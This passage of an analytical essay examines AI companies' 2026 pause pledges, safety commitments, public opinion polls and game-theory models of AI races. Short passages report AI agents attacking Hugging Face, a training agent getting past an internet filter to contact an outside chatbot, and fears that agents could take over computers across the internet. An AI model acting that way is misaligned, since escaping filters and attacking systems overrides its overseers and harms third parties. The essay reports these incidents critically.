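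Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the pause pledge and $380 billion when it dropped it, though the blog doesn't claim that the money caused the change. Kaplan's reasoning about race dynamics is sound as far as it goes, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A promise to pause matters only when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew this one as it came to have more to lose. Nobody outside the company could stop it from doing so, and the same is true of most of the promises AI companies made later in the year.

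### OpenAI's pauses

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI cut back on reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. It paused this training for two weeks on models it meant to release, Axios reported on 18 August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*.

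Altman wrote on 14 September that pacing "will be well worth this cost" and that companies should not wait for a law before strengthening their safeguards, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. He said OpenAI now prepares a "safety case" (a written argument that something is safe enough to do) before some training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. OpenAI's earlier policy focused on the risks of releasing a finished model.

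Six days later, an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

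In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". That is plausible, though they don't give a figure or say how long the pause lasted. The pauses are fairly strong evidence that OpenAI will accept delays once something has gone wrong. They are weaker evidence that it would do so for a danger that hasn't yet appeared, because by September a company in its position had legal and commercial reasons to regain control of its agents even if it thought the risk of extinction was nonsense.

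### Amodei's three steps

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei went further and asked companies to slow down together, and not only after accidents. He feared that within six to 12 months, a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over computers across the entire internet. He explained that he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any great extent, so researchers would have learned little from the extra months. He compared studying those models to understand dangerous AI with experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

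Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
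3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, admitting evaluators. This is the easiest of the three because a company can do it without slowing down. The other two depend on it, because no company will trust a rival's promise to slow down if nobody can inspect the rival's work. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

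Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Hassabis expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk endorsed the essay but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Keeping them from the public would not address Amodei's main worry, which is AI systems helping to build their successors, because that happens inside the company before any public release.

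Anthropic began working with evaluators from METR, one of the organisations that had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Zvi calls this commitment excellent but says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given outsiders access to everything an employee can see, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

A separate METR investigation, which Anthropic had arranged earlier in the year, shows why access matters. On 5 November METR reported that scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, AI's own help accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, and more computing power for training was not the cause. Much of the evidence came from three models Anthropic had not released. It finished training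 one in July, another in August or September and the third in September or October.

Most of the year that METR measured came before Amodei's essay, and he had said that pacing didn't mean halting training, so it would be unfair to conclude that he was asking others to slow down while he sped up. But there is little sign of a slowdown in the weeks after the essay. The company announced two more models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

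Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, as Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The public can't easily check such judgements, because Anthropic removed a lot from the published report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that revealing what drives the acceleration could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a real danger, but secrecy also protects Anthropic's business.

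### The White House accord

Trump and six company heads signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it and called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

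Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. An auditor who visits occasionally and reads what the company provides would learn much less than an evaluator who is there every day, so much depends on how each company applies the accord.

A signatory that ignored the accord would risk angering Trump, which matters to companies that need export licences or government contracts. But Trump opposes a slowdown, so he is more likely to punish a company for embarrassing him than for building AI too fast. The accord required little of the signatories, since each company could decide its own pace.

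### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

Anthropic went further two months later, postponing the pretraining of its next model from November to January. It said it would wait longer if its safety and security weren't good enough by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

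The delay applies to one training run. Smaller research projects are continuing, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, and Anthropic itself will judge in January whether it has made enough progress. METR's evaluators may be able to see whether the run has begun, but they can't forbid it. Lying about the delay became riskier for Anthropic when its shares began trading on 19 November, because investors can sue a listed company that misleads them, though this doesn't make it risky for Anthropic to end the delay.

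The second measure is a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Amodei recommends a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October, so they were probably one or two months apart. At that pace, a 60-to-90-day wait would often last until the next model was finished, and each model could do little to help build its immediate successor. With a 14-day wait, a new model could start helping well before then, and researchers could keep using the previous one in the meantime.

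Amodei argues that even a short wait gives researchers time to examine a new model before it starts work on the next generation. Anthropic may also lengthen the wait. But the two figures suggest that the company will accept 14 days on its own and 60 only if its rivals must do the same.

### OpenAI's proposal of 30 November

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal within hours. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", because an AI far beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if it is perfectly aligned. They also want developers to show they have enough safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They don't say where the thresholds lie, when the first would apply or who would enforce them.

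OpenAI does suggest how to measure the thresholds. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the *N* tokens that really came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

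perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower perplexity.

Pachocki admits that these numbers are hard to compare between companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. For example, two models might give the word "unsafe" a probability of one sixteenth. If the first treats it as one token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the second splits it into "un" and "safe" and gives each a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, although it predicts the word no better. Regulators could correct for this by measuring perplexity per letter on a text that no company had trained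 on, but somebody would have to keep that text secret.

Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements from letting a model reason step by step before it answers, so a model could stay within a perplexity limit and still become much more capable. It can't show how far a model exceeds people either, because years ago language models were already better than most people at guessing the next token.

OpenAI gave up some secrecy by publishing its models' perplexity over time, since rivals can learn from the figures. But outsiders can't verify the figures because they come from the company's internal code. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. For now, the proposal doesn't hold OpenAI to any commitment that anyone could catch it breaking.

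### Spending on data centres

The largest companies kept spending more while their leaders argued about pace. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. In July, Amazon raised its plan further to about $220 billion, and Alphabet raised its plan to as much as $205 billion. Meta planned to roughly double its spending from the year before.

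Zuckerberg opposed a slowdown, while Nadella and Hassabis came to favour one, but all three work for companies on this list. Calvin's complaints against Anthropic also include deals for $500 billion of computing power. Much of the money pays for serving customers rather than training new models, and companies committed some of it before the summer's events. Capital spending therefore doesn't reliably show how fast any one company is training models, but it is good evidence that none of these four expects demand for AI to stall.

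New computing power can also shorten the delay caused by a pause. If a company waits six weeks before starting a 90-day training run, but increases its computing power by a fifth in that time, the run takes 75 days and the model arrives 27 days late instead of 42.

### What the acts cost

| Leader | Statement | Act | Date | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | AI rules would protect large incumbents | Gave $116 million with Horowitz, mainly to Republicans | 2025–26 election cycle | Large donations, some of them for other causes |
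| Greg Brockman | Superintelligence needs limits | Gave $50 million with his wife, mainly to Republican campaigns | 2025–26 election cycle | None directly, as the money was theirs |
| Dario Amodei | AI needs stronger oversight | Anthropic gave about $40 million to Public First Action | By the 2026 election | About $40 million |
| Dario Amodei | AI's risks are serious | Anthropic removed its pledge to pause | February 2026 | None, as it escaped a possible future cost |
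| Sam Altman | Pacing is worth its cost | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | September 2026 | Lost time, with no figure given |
| Sam Altman | Safety must stay ahead of capability | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Delayed sales |
| Jensen Huang | Companies should run as fast as they safely can | Nvidia signed the White House accord | September 2026 | Little or none |
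| Mark Zuckerberg | No industry-wide slowdown is needed | Meta released Muse months late | September 2026 | Several months of sales |
| Dario Amodei | The industry must slow down | Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | November 2026 | At least six weeks in a close race |

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Other news may have moved the price, but investors may have decided that a safer company would keep more customers or attract less regulation. If so, the delay harmed Anthropic less than six weeks of lost progress would suggest.

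Alberto mentions the cynical view that the September essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale. The timing fits, although the essay could also have frightened investors off. The November delay fits that theory less well, because Anthropic announced it 11 days after investors paid $81 billion for shares. The delay could still have helped the company's reputation with regulators, customers and recruits.

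Better security can also justify a delay. Anthropic is using part of the time to make its models harder to steal, and it would have good reason to do that even if Amodei privately thought catastrophe was impossible. Meta's delay of Muse also improved security, so neither delay proves what the company's leader believes about extinction.

Anthropic's decision in January will be more informative. If rivals have released better models by then and Anthropic's security still falls short of its own standard, waiting longer would hurt the company much more than the first six weeks of waiting did.

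## How the public and employees respond

Leaders who dismiss fears about AI may hope to reassure voters, who can demand limits on AI companies, and employees, who can object to their employer's plans. In 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and some of the people building it agreed. That doesn't prove the dismissals failed, because even more people might have been worried without them.

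### Polls on pace and trust

A poll published in October 2026 by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% thought the pace was "about right" and 8% thought it was "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Slightly less than half thought it was highly important to compete with China, the reason leaders often give for not slowing down.

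CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a poll of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, which found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. These views are consistent if people expect China to slow down too, or think America could lose part of its lead and still be ahead.

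The wording of a poll question can change the result a great deal. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach that manages AI's risks and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach. In January, Fox News (2026) asked 1,005 voters how fast Americans were adopting AI, and six in ten said too fast. Opinion probably didn't shift by 20 points in six weeks. The January question had a middle answer, which three in ten chose, while in December voters who were content with the present pace had to choose one of the two approaches.

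The public was already sceptical of rapid AI development three years before Huang's best-known denials. In a 2023 YouGov survey of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In the same survey, 82% didn't trust AI companies to regulate themselves.

Distrust of companies may make reassurance less convincing. Only 27% of adults told Bentley University and Gallup that they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted to gain more power and replace workers, while smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance medicine and science. People who suspect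 self-interested motives have reason to discount Huang's reassurances, but they may also discount Amodei's warnings.

### Why a trend can't isolate what leaders say

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the latest sample was 3,488 adults, interviewed from 22 to 28 June. The figures below, from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), are the percentages who were more concerned than excited. Pew counts independents with the party they lean towards.

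| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 |

Overall concern has hardly changed since 2023 because a ten-point rise among Democrats cancelled out a ten-point fall among Republicans. The stable total therefore doesn't show that warnings and dismissals have no effect. Members of both parties could hear the same statements from Huang and Amodei, so something else, such as party politics or the news they follow, probably explains much of the difference between them. Trump's enthusiasm for AI may have reassured Republicans, although their concern had already fallen by four points in 2024, before he returned to office.

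The only large jump came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT was spreading at the time, and AI leaders were signing the statement on extinction. The totals can't show how much either contributed.

TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) concluded that leaders' efforts to calm fears of job losses hadn't been very effective. It based this on Pew's finding that the share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. The conclusion may be right, but the rise alone doesn't establish it. If Amodei's forecast and news of layoffs would have raised the figure by 12 points, and reassurance lowered it by five, Pew would have found the same seven-point rise as if reassurance had had no effect and the other news had added seven. Also, one of TechRadar's examples, Altman's remark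 that there would be no "jobs apocalypse", dates from the spring of 2026, so people had little time to hear it before Pew's survey.

People's own experience is another possible cause. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, 51% said they used AI to research topics, up from 37% a year earlier, according to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026). Over the same year, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share of workers who feared it could make their own jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Pew found for the first time that a majority of adults under 30, who face a weak market for entry-level jobs, were more concerned than excited. Those who can't find a first job may give little weight to Huang's statements about employment.

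### Perceived risk and support for rules

Dismissals could also weaken support for regulation by making AI seem less risky. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025 to examine what kind of regulation people want and who wants it most.

Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied whether a proposal aimed to protect people or to promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation, about four times the effect of either other feature. The least popular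 combination was national rules written by technology firms to promote innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg say this is close to the current American approach, which Huang wants to keep.

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people whether AI was an opportunity or a risk to society, and how strongly they agreed that it required regulation. Average support for regulation was 5.28 on a seven-point scale. After adjusting for country, age, education and other characteristics, they found that people who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. People with high trust in technology firms scored only 0.13 points higher than people with low trust, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

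These results about risk and trust are associations from an analysis that Lundgren and Tallberg hadn't planned in advance. Fear of AI may lead people to support regulation, but people who favour regulation in general may be more likely to see AI as dangerous. Support for regulation was lowest among people who rated AI as equally a risk and an opportunity, at 0.21 points below the optimists. So a leader who convinced people that AI was a great opportunity wouldn't necessarily make them oppose regulation.

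Trust was more strongly linked to people's views in an earlier American study. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 adults. Its findings are also associations, and they are given in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. One standard deviation more trust in AI companies went with 0.27 standard deviations less support for slowing AI down. This fell to 0.14 after accounting for perceived risk, so about half of the link overlaps with the tendency of people who trust the companies to see less danger. Perceived risk had a stronger link, with one standard deviation more of it going with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing down.

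The two studies may differ on trust because they asked about different policies. A person who trusts Google can agree that AI needs regulation, as several company leaders do, and still see no reason to slow Google down. If so, reassurance from leaders might weaken support for a slowdown more than support for regulation generally. The studies also covered different countries and years, and Bullock and colleagues asked specifically about trust in AI companies.

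### Experiments on messages about AI risk

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) uses randomised experiments to test the common complaint that leaders who warn of extinction distract people from present problems such as biased decisions and misinformation.

In 2024 Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 British participants in the second. Some people read five headlines with short introductions about AI catastrophe, others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the items would differ only in content.

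The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. Ratings on a ten-point scale in the third experiment rose by 0.31 points, but that increase could be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the many tests they had run.

The experiments showed no consistent sign that reading about catastrophe distracted people from AI's immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read about catastrophe also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points out of five. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after adjustment, and the larger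 third experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction. People in the third experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe.

Individual readers can apparently worry about both current harms and catastrophe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this does not settle whether talk of catastrophe diverts funding or regulators' attention. A senator may be equally worried about deepfakes and extinction but have time to hold a hearing on only one.

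Hoes and Gilardi tested warnings, so their results are only indirect evidence about dismissals. They found that a few short texts can shift people's views on catastrophe, at least briefly. A dismissal might shift those views back by a similar amount, or by less if readers suspect the speaker's motives. The study's closest equivalent to reassurance was its headlines about AI's benefits, but reading that AI helps doctors is different from hearing a chief executive call human extinction nonsense.

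Researchers could test how persuasive these dismissals are with four groups of readers. One group would read Huang's "complete nonsense" remark, and another would read the same words from a professor with no financial stake in AI. A third would read Huang's remark followed by a reply from Amodei, and a fourth would read something unrelated. Comparing the first two groups would show whether Huang's interests make him less persuasive, and comparing the first and third would show how much of the effect remains after a reply. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether the effect lasts.

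News stories often quote a dismissal next to a warning. In experiments on this format published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many experts on a panel took each side of various issues, and also showed some of them a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling whether the experts largely agreed on an issue or were divided, even though they had the full count. A report that quotes one leader who fears extinction and one who doesn't might make expert opinion look evenly split in the same way. But Koehler measured how much people thought experts agreed, which may not affect how afraid people are. The format is also less misleading about the risk of extinction from AI than about a settled question, because AI researchers do disagree widely about that risk.

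### Signatures and resignations

Employees of AI companies can compare what their leaders say with what they see at work. People from several frontier developers, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed the July statement "Pacing the Frontier". It asked only for the option to gain more time, not for an immediate slowdown.

Employees chose whether to sign, so the signatures don't show what most of them think. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared their employer's reaction or never seen the statement. Comparing companies is also difficult, because signing is safer when the chief executive has signed. Suppose half the researchers at each of two companies support the request. If 60% of supporters sign at a company whose chief executive has signed, and 10% sign at a company whose chief executive opposes a slowdown, 30% of all researchers will have signed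 at the first company and 5% at the second. The first company's researchers would look six times as worried, although support was the same at both.

Two researchers, Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton, resigned in September. Coxon left Anthropic because of concerns about the race to develop AI, so a leader's assurance that engineers can make each product safe would not have addressed his concerns.

Resignations are an even worse guide to general opinion than signatures. A researcher who agrees with Huang has no reason to quit in protest, and one who stays, as Evan Hubinger did, may still be worried. The AI Impacts surveys probably reached too few people at frontier developers to show what staff there think. A confidential survey of randomly chosen staff at each company would be better evidence, if they trusted that their employer couldn't identify them.

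## How a leader's words can speed up or slow a race

Rival companies also hear a leader's public statements and may speed up or slow down in response. Formal models of races help to work out when that would happen, because the modeler must state exactly what each company wants and what it believes about the others.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

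A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, teams don't mind who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. They all choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team then cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so the cut gains it ε*se*/μ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at

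*s* = μ/(*en*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Raising μ to 1.5, which makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners, lowers the chance for two teams to 25%.

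Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
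| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leading team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to skimp on safety.

A leader's words could affect two of these quantities. Saying that it would be terrible if a rival won may raise enmity, and boasting about an unreleased AI system gives rivals information about capability. But the model can't represent the effect of dismissing risk, because it assumes that every team judges the danger correctly.

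Suppose instead that two teams, with an enmity of 1 and μ equal to 1.5, both think every risk is four-fifths of its true size. Each now thinks that a cut of ε reduces its expected utility by 0.8ε/2 and that winning is worth 1 − 0.8(1 − *s*). The same reasoning gives a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.75, so the true chance of disaster doubles from 25% to 50%, though the teams would put it at 40%. A fairly small error about risk can therefore cause a large fall in safety, because each team is also responding to the other's cuts.

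### What rivals believe about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two states compete to build a powerful military technology, such as advanced AI, and being ahead only improves a state's odds. How much it improves them depends on the race's decisiveness, *m*. If a state's score is *d* higher than its rival's, then

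chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−*md*))

A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, and a 73% chance when *m* is 10. More decisive races, those with a higher *m*, are usually more dangerous because the same cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more.

Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress may raise the danger unnecessarily. A leader can therefore encourage corner-cutting without mentioning risk. Zuckerberg's claim that a month's delay could seriously damage American leadership suggests that even a small lead could be decisive, and a rival who believes this has more reason to hurry.

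In this model, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness (*m*). In one set of simulations with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when *m* was below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would think itself too far behind to compete. But American officials couldn't check the claim, and they responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961 they had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. By 1965 they had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who include this among their historical examples, suggest that credible information about Soviet capabilities might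 have prevented the race. That seems optimistic for two Cold War superpowers, and they chose the example to illustrate their model rather than to test it.

The part of their work most relevant to leaders' dismissals of risk is about states that care about disaster to different degrees. On average, races are at least as safe, and often safer, when the states have more to lose from disaster. A state that cares a lot also chooses less safety against a rival that cares little than against one that also cares a lot. So a leader who convinces his rivals that he isn't afraid might make them less careful, even if they are as afraid as before.

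### An invented race between two companies

The effect of a leader's words is easier to trace in a smaller example with invented numbers. Two companies are competing for a prize worth 100, and each would lose 400 in a catastrophe. To keep the arithmetic simple, the winner collects the prize even if there is a catastrophe.

If both companies pace, there is no risk and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 50. If only one races, it wins 80% of the time, but there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. The racer expects 80 − 40 = 40, and its rival expects 20 − 40 = −20. If both race, each again has an even chance of winning, but the chance of catastrophe is 15%, so each expects 50 − 60 = −10.

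A company that is sure what its rival will do should do the same, since pacing yields 50 rather than 40 if the rival paces, and racing yields −10 rather than −20 if the rival races. If it thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*, it expects 50*p* − 20(1 − *p*) from pacing and 40*p* − 10(1 − *p*) from racing, so pacing is better only if *p* is above one half. Both companies want both to pace, but neither will do so without enough trust in the other.

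Now suppose a leader persuades both companies that the risks are half as large, 5% for a lone racer and 7.5% if both race.

| Each company's expected result | Original risks | Believed risks halved | Halved, with a penalty of 25 for racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It races alone | 40 | 60 | 35 |
| It paces while its rival races | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | −10 | 20 | −5 |

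When the companies believe the risks are half as large, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each expects more from racing whatever its rival does, 60 rather than 50 if the rival paces and 20 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both race and expect 20 each, although they could have had 50 each by pacing. Trust no longer helps, because even a company that is certain its rival will pace does better by racing.

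A penalty of more than 20 for racing makes pacing the better choice whatever the rival does. A penalty between 10 and 20 only restores the original problem, in which each company paces if it trusts the other enough.

If the original risks were correct, the dismissal has moved each company from 50 to −10. If the speaker was right and the risks are half as large, each company still ends up with 20 instead of 50. An accurate dismissal can therefore leave both companies worse off if nothing else restrains them.

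*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest and makes its opponents more likely to race too. It rejects the view, often held by people who want to race, that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In the invented example, the two sides could agree about everything except the size of the risk and still disagree about whether pacing is possible.

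### Lowering the believed risk

Even a small drop in the believed risks can matter. If both companies come to think the risks are a tenth smaller, each needs to be 67% sure that its rival will pace before it will pace too, up from 50%. If the believed risks fall by more than a quarter, neither company will pace, however much it trusts its rival. Warnings that raised the believed risks by more than half would lead each company to pace even if it expected its rival to race.

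Fudenberg and Koh (2026) wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* in response to Amodei's September essay and found the same three-way pattern in a much richer model. Two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate, *g*, between zero and the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster can happen whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

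Two firms that start level with each other and with safety can't keep pacing if the risk of disaster per unit of time is below (1 − *g*)(α − β). Between that figure and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is still an equilibrium, but a race in which both firms always go at top speed is not.

In one of their illustrations, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, which puts the two limits at 0.5 and 1. Suppose the risk is a constant 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety. Firms that know this can sustain pacing permanently, but not if a dismissal leads both to believe that the risk is half as high, at 0.45. The same happened in the invented example.

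*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues against giving so much importance to the believed risk. A catastrophe would harm every competitor equally, whoever caused it, so its size cancels out when a competitor decides whether to wait or deploy. Suppose that, in the invented example, the chance of catastrophe were 10% whether one company raced or both did. A company whose rival was already racing would lose the same 40 on average whether it raced or paced. It would therefore race, because its share of the prize would be 50 if it raced and 20 if it paced. Making the catastrophe ten times worse wouldn't change that. But the size of the catastrophe would still matter to a company whose rival was pacing, because its own decision to race would create the risk. The argument is therefore strongest when companies believe somebody else will build dangerous AI anyway.

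It is also unclear how often one leader can change another's estimate of the danger. Frontier developers have their own researchers and test results, so Huang's "0%" is unlikely to have persuaded Amodei. Directors and investors who don't see those results may be easier to persuade, and they can pressure a company to go faster.

### Making rivals expect a race

A dismissal can start a race even if the rival doesn't believe it. Suppose Company A is confident that the original risks are right, but hears Company B's leader say that the danger is half as large. If A thinks the leader is sincere, it can work out that B will race whatever A does. A's best reply is to race too, since −10 is better than −20. Coxon said that people at Anthropic reasoned about their rivals in much the same way.

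In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this kind of distrust between two firms. Each firm can stop permanently but isn't sure whether its rival is the kind that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A leader who seems indifferent to danger makes his company look more like the kind that never stops.

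An experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, gives this some support. It paired people in a game of at least five rounds. In each round, a player could develop AI safely and move one step, or develop it unsafely, move one and a half steps and earn a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised that player's own risk of a setback at the end, but the setback could happen only if the player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

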